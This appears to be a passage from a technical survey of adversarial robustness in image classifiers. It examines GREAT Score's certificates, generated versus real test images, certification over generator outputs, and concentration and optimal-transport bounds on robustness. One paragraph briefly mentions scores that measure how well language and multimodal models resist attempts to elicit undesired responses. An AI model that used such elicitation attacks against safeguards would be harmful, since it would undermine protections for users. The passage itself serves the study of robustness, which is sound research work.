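The formula would be valid if the margin's Lipschitz constant with respect to the image were at most 0.80. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in limits on steepness, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain that one cannot assume this because the Lipschitz constant of a standard feed-forward network is unknown after ordinary training, and multiplying the layers' constants usually overestimates it greatly. Their certificate for $\ell_2$ perturbations is the margin divided by $\sqrt2\,L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. GREAT Score's formula would therefore hold for a network designed to have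 $L \le 0.56$.

Randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image itself and averages the classifier's outputs, also meets the condition. *Lecture 14* (2019), the lecture note that Li and colleagues cite for their lemma, uses the lemma for this purpose and points out that smoothing changes the classifier. The guarantee then applies only to the smoothed version. Justifying the constant in GREAT Score this way would require noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel value, as large as the full brightness range.

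Li and colleagues compared their scores with distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack. They tested one network on 20 generated images, and every score was below the attack's distance. Across 17 CIFAR-10 networks, average scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.58 and average attack distances from 1.08 to 1.94. These results only weakly support a guarantee, since no score can exceed 1.25 and all 17 networks came from a leaderboard of robust models.

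An ordinary network would be a harder test of the certificate. For a quarter of generated CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation no larger than 0.02% of an image's typical length changed the prediction of the standard Wide ResNet that Fawzi and colleagues tested. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is a distance of at most 0.011. The certificate could hold for the correctly labelled images among these only if their margins were below 0.01.

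The project page for *GREAT Score* still describes the score as a certified lower bound, and Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) build on it in *GF-Score* to produce certified scores for each class. They caution that the bound may be loose when a network's confidences are poorly calibrated. However, the bound can be false when the network is overconfident.

### How many images the score needs

A score from $n$ images only approximates the average over everything the generator can produce. Li and colleagues prove that the error is at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

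$$n \ge \frac{32e\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With the 500 images used, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.80 at 95% confidence. This bound is larger than any uncalibrated score in the CIFAR-10 study. The proof leaves out the factor $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, and restoring it raises the bound to 1.00.

This weak guarantee comes from the inequality they chose. Shah and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, which gives

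$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\pi\ln(2/\delta)}{4n}}.$$

For the same 500 images, the error is at most 0.076. This is small enough to separate high scores from low ones, but not to rank the five lowest, which lie between 0.11 and 0.16.

Scores seem to be more stable in practice than either theorem guarantees. Li and colleagues recomputed one network's score with between 50 and 10,000 generated images and found that it was quite stable from about 500 onwards. They also scored all 17 networks on 500 real test images, and the scores that Shah and colleagues report for the same networks differ from these by at most 0.01. (Shah and colleagues describe using generated images, but their scores match the real-image ones much more closely, so they probably come from the test set.)

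### Rankings before and after calibration

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack on real test images. For the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, AutoAttack could perturb each image by an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 0.5. Li and colleagues compared this ranking with the rankings from GREAT Score and from AutoAttack on 500 images generated by StyleGAN2. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

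| Rankings compared | Uncalibrated | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| GREAT Score and RobustBench | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| GREAT Score and attacks on generated images | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| RobustBench and attacks on generated images | 0.73 | – |

The reported correlation of 0.66 appears to come from the real images. Recomputing it from the published scores gives 0.6618 for the 500 test images, which matches the reported value exactly, and 0.62 for the generated images. By this measure, replacing test images with generated ones made the ranking slightly worse.

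Calibration adjusts how a network's raw outputs become confidences. Li and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on the generated images to find a short successful perturbation for each. They then searched for the temperature (a number that controls how sharp the confidences are) that made the networks' ranking by score most similar to their ranking by attack distance. Running these attacks removes much of the method's speed advantage.

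The result depends heavily on the function that produces the confidences. Li and colleagues tried four designs and tuned the temperature for each. The correlations with RobustBench were −0.50, −0.25, 0.71 and 0.90, so two designs tended to rank the more robust networks lower. They chose the best design by comparing all four on the same 17 networks, so 0.90 may overstate how well the method would rank new networks.

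Calibration also shows that the score does not measure distance to the decision boundary. It raised one network's score from 0.124 to 1.116, even though it preserves the order of the network's outputs and so cannot move the boundary. Calibrated scores reached 1.216, or 97% of the maximum. At that level, nearly every margin is close to 1, and the score mostly measures accuracy on the generated images.

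Shah and colleagues avoid running attacks by choosing the temperature at which the scores rank the networks most nearly in order of accuracy on unperturbed images. This gave a correlation of 0.87 with RobustBench on CIFAR-10. The method works only where more accurate networks are also more robust, which they acknowledge may not hold across very different designs. If it does hold, ranking the networks by accuracy alone might do nearly as well.

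The evidence for ImageNet is more limited. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 without calibration, but they tested only five networks. A random ordering would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. RobustBench has no $\ell_2$ ranking for ImageNet, so they compared their $\ell_2$ score with an $\ell_\infty$ ranking. Shah and colleagues also tested five networks and found correlations of 0.9 before calibration and 1.0 after it.

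Scores for separate classes may be more informative than the overall ranking. Shah and colleagues found that cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, and automobiles had the highest in 10. They also found larger gaps between the best and worst classes in networks with higher overall scores. That trend partly reflects scale, because a network with low confidence everywhere cannot have large gaps. The high-scoring networks were generally more even on their normalised measure of inequality. Engstrom2019 had an overall score of 0.126 and an inequality of 0.327, while Rebuffi_extra had an overall score of 0.465 and an inequality of 0.135.

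The method needs only confidences, so it can also test online services whose networks are hidden. Li and colleagues generated 500 faces for each of four groups and sent them to six services that classify gender. Every service scored lower on faces with glasses, and on one service, attacks also succeeded more often against those faces. Comparisons within a service are more trustworthy than comparisons between services, since a provider could raise its score by reporting more extreme confidences.

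Researchers have since applied the margin idea to other kinds of models. *GRE Score*, by Li, Chen and Ho, uses generated text and margins in refusal scores to estimate how well language models resist attempts to elicit undesired responses. *Retention Score* covers similar attacks on models that take both images and text, and reports that Google Gemini's security settings significantly affected its score.

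### Attacks on generated and real images

AutoAttack's results do not depend on the margin theorem, so they are the better evidence of what changes when generated images replace real ones. All 17 CIFAR-10 networks had higher robust accuracy on StyleGAN2 images than on real test images, by 4.9 to 14.2 points, with an average of 10.8. The table groups the networks by training data.

| Training data | Networks | Real images | StyleGAN2 images | Gain |
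|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 plus images from other collections | 3 | 80.5% | 86.3% | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 plus DDPM images | 6 | 77.1% | 88.8% | 11.6 |
| Other | 8 | 70.8% | 82.9% | 12.1 |

Sampling error is too small to explain these gains. An accuracy of 87% on 500 images has a standard error of 1.5 points, so even the smallest gain is about three standard errors. The 17 results are not independent, because every network classified the same 500 images, but the average gain is still about seven standard errors.

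Wrong labels would normally lower a classifier's measured accuracy. If StyleGAN2 produces a dog when asked for a cat, a classifier that answers "dog" counts as wrong. The best network predicted the intended label on 90.6% of generated images under attack, so at most 9.4% can have a label that disagrees with its prediction. The gains might have been even larger without those errors.

The most likely explanation is that the generated images were unusually easy. Fifteen of the 17 networks also had larger average margins on them than on real test images. The other two have identical scores on both sets to three decimal places, which may be a copying error. The choice of generator may have contributed, because Li and colleagues picked the GAN with the highest Inception score, which rewards images that a standard classifier labels confidently. A GAN would also produce easier images if it omitted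 rare or ambiguous photographs, or if it partly copied the classifiers' training images.

The networks also ranked differently on generated images. The two most robust networks on real images, both trained with extra photographs, fell to sixth and eleventh on StyleGAN2 images. Of the six networks trained on DDPM images, five took the top five places, up from third, fourth, sixth, ninth and eleventh, and the other rose from eighth to seventh. For example, of two networks from the same research team, the one trained with extra photographs scored 82.3% on real images and 87.2% on generated ones, while the one trained with DDPM images scored 80.4% and 90.6%. Training on one generator's images may prepare a network for another's, which would give it an unfair advantage in tests on generated images.

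Results for ImageNet went mostly the other way, as the table shows for images from BigGAN.

| Network | Real images | BigGAN images | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 38.1% | 30.4% | −7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 35.0% | 25.8% | −9.2 |
| Engstrom2019 | 29.2% | 30.6% | +1.4 |
| Wong2020 | 26.2% | 19.2% | −7.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 25.3% | 19.6% | −5.7 |

The small increase is within sampling error, but each of the four drops is at least three standard errors. Label errors and distorted objects are plausible causes of the drops, because BigGAN must generate 1,000 classes, and Ravuri and Vinyals found that a deeper version represented some of them very poorly. The attacks may also have differed. Li and colleagues describe AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, but the ImageNet leaderboard uses an $\ell_\infty$ limit, and they do not state clearly which limit they applied to the BigGAN images.

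The error can have either sign, so it cannot be corrected by assuming that generated tests are always too easy. Testing each network on unperturbed generated images would help separate the causes, as would asking people to label a sample of them. If a network already fails on many unperturbed images, those failures come from the labels or image quality rather than from the attack.

### Certifying sets of generator outputs

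GREAT Score is meant to guarantee a classifier's behaviour around individual generated images. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) instead consider all the images a generator produces along a straight line between two latent vectors. To obtain such a line, they encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image. The images in between show the head at intermediate angles, and they aim to prove that a classifier for an attribute such as baldness gives the same answer for all of them.

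Most earlier verification methods enclose the possible images in a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its members. This approach fails here because any convex set that contains a face turned left and the same face turned right also contains their pixel average, a meaningless double exposure. If the classifier misclassifies that image, the method cannot prove anything about the real outputs.

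ApproxLine, a method from Mirman and colleagues, follows the line through the generator and the classifier one layer at a time. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so each layer turns a line segment into a chain of shorter segments. Tracking every segment gives an exact answer, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with depth. ApproxLine therefore replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes that enclose them, and calculates the range of possible values for each box.

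Each segment or box also carries a share of the probability along the original line. At the end, summing the shares of the pieces that lie entirely within one predicted class gives a guaranteed lower bound on that class's probability. Adding the shares of the pieces that lie only partly within it gives an upper bound. In a worked example, a box with 60% of the probability lies entirely within the class, and the remaining segment includes a point outside it, so the lower bound is 60%. The method can handle networks with nearly 100,000 neurons.

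Unlike the latent searches described earlier, this analysis cannot miss an error on the line it checks. However, a single line has zero probability under a high-dimensional Gaussian, so proofs about separate lines do not bound in-distribution adversarial risk. The certificate also covers implausible images on the line, so if the line crosses a gap between classes, the classifier may fail because of images that could never occur.

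*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) changes the generator to make certification easier. During training, the method picks two latent vectors and a random point between them. An added loss term encourages the image generated at that point to lie the same fraction of the way along the shortest path between the images generated from the two vectors. The method keeps the original objective to preserve image quality. Steady movement through the latent space makes the certified set easier to interpret, but it also puts more samples in any gaps between classes, as smoother generators generally do.

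## Estimating the limit from real samples alone

Researchers can also use real images to estimate how robust any classifier could be, without training a generator. Most of these methods look for a set of errors that an adversary would find hard to reach. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these methods have found such sets easily, so the limits they imply explain little of the fragility of trained networks. Another method pairs similar images from different classes and needs no assumption about a classifier's ordinary error rate.

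### How much a set must grow

For a set of inputs $E$, let $E_\epsilon$ be its expansion, meaning every input within $\epsilon$ of $E$. The concentration function of a distribution $\mu$ is the smallest probability that an expanded set can have if the original set has probability at least $\alpha$:

$$h(\mu,\alpha,\epsilon) = \inf\big\{\mu(E_\epsilon) : \mu(E)\ge\alpha\big\}.$$

Concentration of measure is the phenomenon in which every set of moderate probability grows to cover almost everything, even when $\epsilon$ is small.

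To connect this with robustness, let $E$ be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong. The classifier's ordinary risk is then $\mu(E)$, and its adversarial risk is $\mu(E_\epsilon)$. Conversely, for any set $E$ there is a function that makes errors there and nowhere else. For the set $\mathcal F_\alpha$ of classifiers with an error rate of at least $\alpha$, intrinsic robustness is therefore

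$$\mathrm{Rob}^\epsilon_\mu(\mathcal F_\alpha) = 1 - h(\mu,\alpha,\epsilon).$$

The caps based on generators use the isoperimetric inequality to bound $h$ from below, while the methods in this section estimate it from images.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* uses "concentrated" in nearly the opposite sense, to describe a distribution that puts a large probability on a set of small volume. It proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has this property.

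### Searching for a set that grows slowly

A search over all possible sets would be useless with a finite sample. If no two images in the sample are within $\epsilon$ of each other, any 5% of them form a set whose expansion contains none of the rest, so the estimate of $h$ would be 5% whatever the distribution. The search must therefore use simple sets, so that the share of a sample inside a set, or inside its expansion, is close to the true probability.

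*Empirically Measuring Concentration* does this for the $\ell_\infty$ norm with sets that consist of everything outside $T$ boxes. The method clusters images from the densest parts of the training data and encloses each cluster in a box. It places the errors at least $\epsilon$ outside these boxes, so expanding the error set by $\epsilon$ cannot reach into them. For the $\ell_2$ norm, it uses unions of balls instead. The paper proves that both estimates converge to $h$ if the number of boxes or balls and the number of samples grow together at suitable rates. It also tests sets defined by neural networks, which the theory does not cover, and reports a large gap between training and test results.

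Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a half-space, $w\cdot x + b \le 0$. The $\ell_\infty$ distance from an image outside it to the half-space is

$$\frac{w\cdot x + b}{\|w\|_1},$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $w$. The expansion is therefore another half-space, and finding its share of the sample only requires counting. A good direction $w$ is one along which images vary greatly relative to $\|w\|_1$. The algorithm takes candidates from the principal components of the images, raises their entries to different powers, and keeps the half-space that grows least. Prescott and colleagues searched on half of each dataset and measured the result on the other half.

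The table gives the adversarial risk of the best error regions on test images, with $\alpha = 1\%$ for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$ perturbation | Boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 5.9% | 1.5% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 13.7% | 5.7% |
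| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

A one-pixel example shows why the last column is so low. Suppose one pixel's brightness has a Gaussian distribution over images, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a classifier is wrong only on the 5% of images where that pixel is darkest. An adversary limited to 8/255 can darken the pixel by only an eighth of a standard deviation. The adversarial risk is then $\Phi(-1.645 + 0.125) = 6.4\%$, about the same as the half-space estimate.

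### What the search can miss

The region a search finds grows at least as much as the best possible one. Apart from sampling error, the search therefore overestimates $h$ and underestimates the limit on robustness. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the limit is at least about 93.7%, and it cannot exceed 95% because the classifiers in question already get 5% wrong. The box search had estimated the limit at 81.9%, and the increase to 93.7% came entirely from a better search.

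Prescott and colleagues divide the total error into three parts. The family of candidate sets may not contain the best set, the sample may misrepresent the distribution, and the algorithm may miss the best member of the family. A richer family reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. At 8/255, the box search used 40 boxes, and its region had an adversarial risk of 13.7% on training images but 18.1% on test images. In the main convergence theorem, 40 boxes correspond to a sample of at least $40^4$ (2.56 million) images. The researchers chose the number of boxes that did best on the test images, so the test figure is slightly optimistic.

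Half-spaces need fewer samples, but the theoretical requirement is still large. Under the theorem, estimating the growth of the best half-space within $\delta$ requires a constant times $n\log n/\delta^2$ images, where $n$ is the number of values per image. For CIFAR-10 and $\delta = 0.01$, that is about 250 million times the constant. Measuring the half-space actually found is much easier. With 30,000 test images, the standard error of the 6.3% figure is only about 0.14 points.

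On artificial data from a 784-dimensional Gaussian, the half-space search estimated $h$ at 84.18% for $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 1$, close to the true value of 84.13%. Every region the box search found covered everything once expanded. The Gaussian is an easy test for the half-space search because half-spaces are the optimal sets for that distribution.

In the 2019 box search, one adversarially trained MNIST network appeared close to the limit, with an adversarial risk of 10.7% against an estimated minimum of 8.3%. The half-space results suggest that the gap looked small because the box search was weaker. But Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any training method could learn the hypothetical classifier behind each estimate.

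### Errors where people disagree

Images with one dark pixel are not especially hard to classify, so no trained network would make all its errors on them. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, prove a similar point for two classes with Gaussian distributions. The error region that grows least is a half-space at the outer edge of one class, far from the boundary between the two, and even a simple classifier would label the points in it correctly.

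They therefore require the error region to contain images whose labels are uncertain. Let $\eta_y(x)$ be the share of people who assign label $y$ to image $x$, and let $c$ be the label in the dataset. The uncertainty of the image is

$$1 - \eta_c(x) + \max_{y\ne c}\eta_y(x).$$

Label uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the dataset's label, 1 if people split evenly between that label and one other, and 2 if they all choose the same different label. Zhang and Evans took people's labels from CIFAR-10H, which records several for each CIFAR-10 test image. Average uncertainty was below 0.1 over all test images but between 0.17 and 0.23 over those that leading robust networks got wrong. They then searched for the region that grows least among those with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17.

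The table shows the estimated limits on robustness for CIFAR-10 at $\alpha = 5\%$, using the same search with and without this condition.

| Perturbation | Without labels | With label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| $\ell_2$, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
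| $\ell_2$, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At 8/255, the drop of 1.4 points is not much larger than the variation between runs. The limit fell further, from about 90% to about 82%, for classifiers with an error rate of at least 8%. The best network with that error rate had a robust accuracy of 66% at the time.

Zhang and Evans describe 82% as the most one can hope for, but their search has the same bias as the earlier ones. A better search could find a region that meets the condition and grows less, which would raise the limit. The threshold of 0.17 also comes from existing networks, so the limit does not apply to a future network whose errors fall on clearer images. A classifier that agrees with people also counts as making an error where the dataset's label is wrong.

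Their evidence that ambiguous images matter is stronger. When they let one robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with an uncertainty above 0.7, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It would have risen to 60.7% if the network had failed under attack on every removed image. The network failed on about 85% of them, compared with 40.5% of the whole test set. In practice, a network would have to recognise such images without asking people, and an automatic method for finding label errors matched the human judgements only weakly.

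### Pairing images from different classes

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives a limit that also applies to classifiers with no ordinary errors. As in the proof about ARC, an adversary can move two images that are at most $2\epsilon$ apart to their midpoint. If the images belong to different classes, any classifier then gets one of them wrong.

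A lower bound on adversarial risk comes from pairing images across two equally common classes so that as many pairs as possible are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. If these close pairs include a share $q$ of each class, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least $q/2$. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches this bound exactly. With ten images in each class and four close pairs, for example, the lowest possible risk is 4/20, or 20%. In optimal transport terms, a pair has cost 0 if it is close and 1 otherwise, and the lowest average cost is $1-q$. An error here means any answer other than the original image's label, as in benchmarks.

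They computed the bound for 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under $\ell_2$ perturbations, adversarially trained networks did worse than the bound required, and the gap grew with $\epsilon$. Adversarial training no longer converged beyond $\epsilon = 3.8$ on MNIST and $\epsilon = 1.5$ on CIFAR-10. Under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the bound was almost always zero until $\epsilon = 0.5$, where every image can become the same grey. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distances between CIFAR-10 training images, which show that no two images from different classes can be perturbed into the same image until $\epsilon$ reaches 0.106, more than three times the usual 8/255.

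A small sample tends to make this bound too weak. On average, the best classifier for the whole distribution has the same risk on a random sample as on the distribution. The best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. The computed minimum risk is therefore too low on average, and the limit on robustness is too high. A bound of zero from a few thousand images does not show that the true minimum is zero.

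The limit can be computed exactly for Gaussian classes. Suppose two classes have means $\pm\theta$ and independent features with variance 1, where one entry of $\theta$ is 2 and another 400 are 0.1. Without an adversary, the lowest possible error rate is $\Phi(-2.83) \approx 0.2\%$. An $\ell_\infty$ adversary with $\epsilon = 0.1$ can cancel the 400 weak features and reduce the strong one to 1.9, which raises the minimum to 2.9%. The best classifier then ignores the weak features, although they are useful when there is no adversary.

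Later work extended the method to more than two classes, where three or more images can meet at one point. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) found that including these larger groups hardly changed the bounds, and that current robust classifiers were still far from optimal. Larger perturbations, more images or more classes made the calculation slow. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, sped it up by leaving out the larger groups, which still gives a valid lower bound on the loss, though possibly a weaker one. They tested their algorithms on MNIST and CIFAR-10. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extended the theory from error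 rates to other losses, including cross-entropy, which most networks minimise in training.

### Real samples compared with a generator

The methods rely on different information, and their estimates tend to err in different directions.

| Method | Relies on | Minimum error rate | Likely error in the limit on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator for each class | A faithful generator and its Lipschitz constant | Yes | Too low if the constant is underestimated |
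| Region search | Real images and a family of sets | Yes | Too low |
| Region search with label uncertainty | The same, plus several human labels per image | Yes | Too low |
| Pairing across classes | Real images with one label each | No | Too high |

A generator's smoothness constrains every possible error region, so a correct Lipschitz constant for the generator gives a lower bound on $h$. A region search gives an upper bound because it examines only one family of regions. Running the search on samples from the same generator would therefore bracket the true value of $h$ for that generator's distribution.

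The search can also show that a generator misrepresents real data. For CIFAR-10, $\alpha = 5\%$ and an $\ell_2$ perturbation of 0.49, *Empirically Measuring Concentration* found a region with an adversarial risk of 5.8% on test images. If a generator-based cap on robust accuracy for the same classifiers and perturbation fell clearly below 94.2%, it would be wrong for CIFAR-10, even if it were correct for the generator.

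A generator can supply far more images than a dataset, which would help most with pairing, since larger samples contain closer pairs. But if it produces blends of two classes, some pairs will be closer than any real pair, and the computed minimum risk could be too high for real data. Real samples avoid this problem but cannot replace a generator for measuring in-distribution risk, because the search counts a photograph as vulnerable if it is close to any image in a half-space, including the many that no camera would produce.

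Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that earlier estimates of concentration used only low-resolution images and did not test the effect of resolution. A simple example suggests that higher resolution need not make the limit much stricter. Suppose average brightness is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.12, and a classifier is wrong only on the darkest 5% of images by that measure. A perturbation with a root-mean-square change of 8/255 per pixel value can lower the average by at most 8/255, so the adversarial risk is at most about 8.3% at any resolution. On these assumptions, concentration would explain little of the rise in vulnerability that they found in trained networks.
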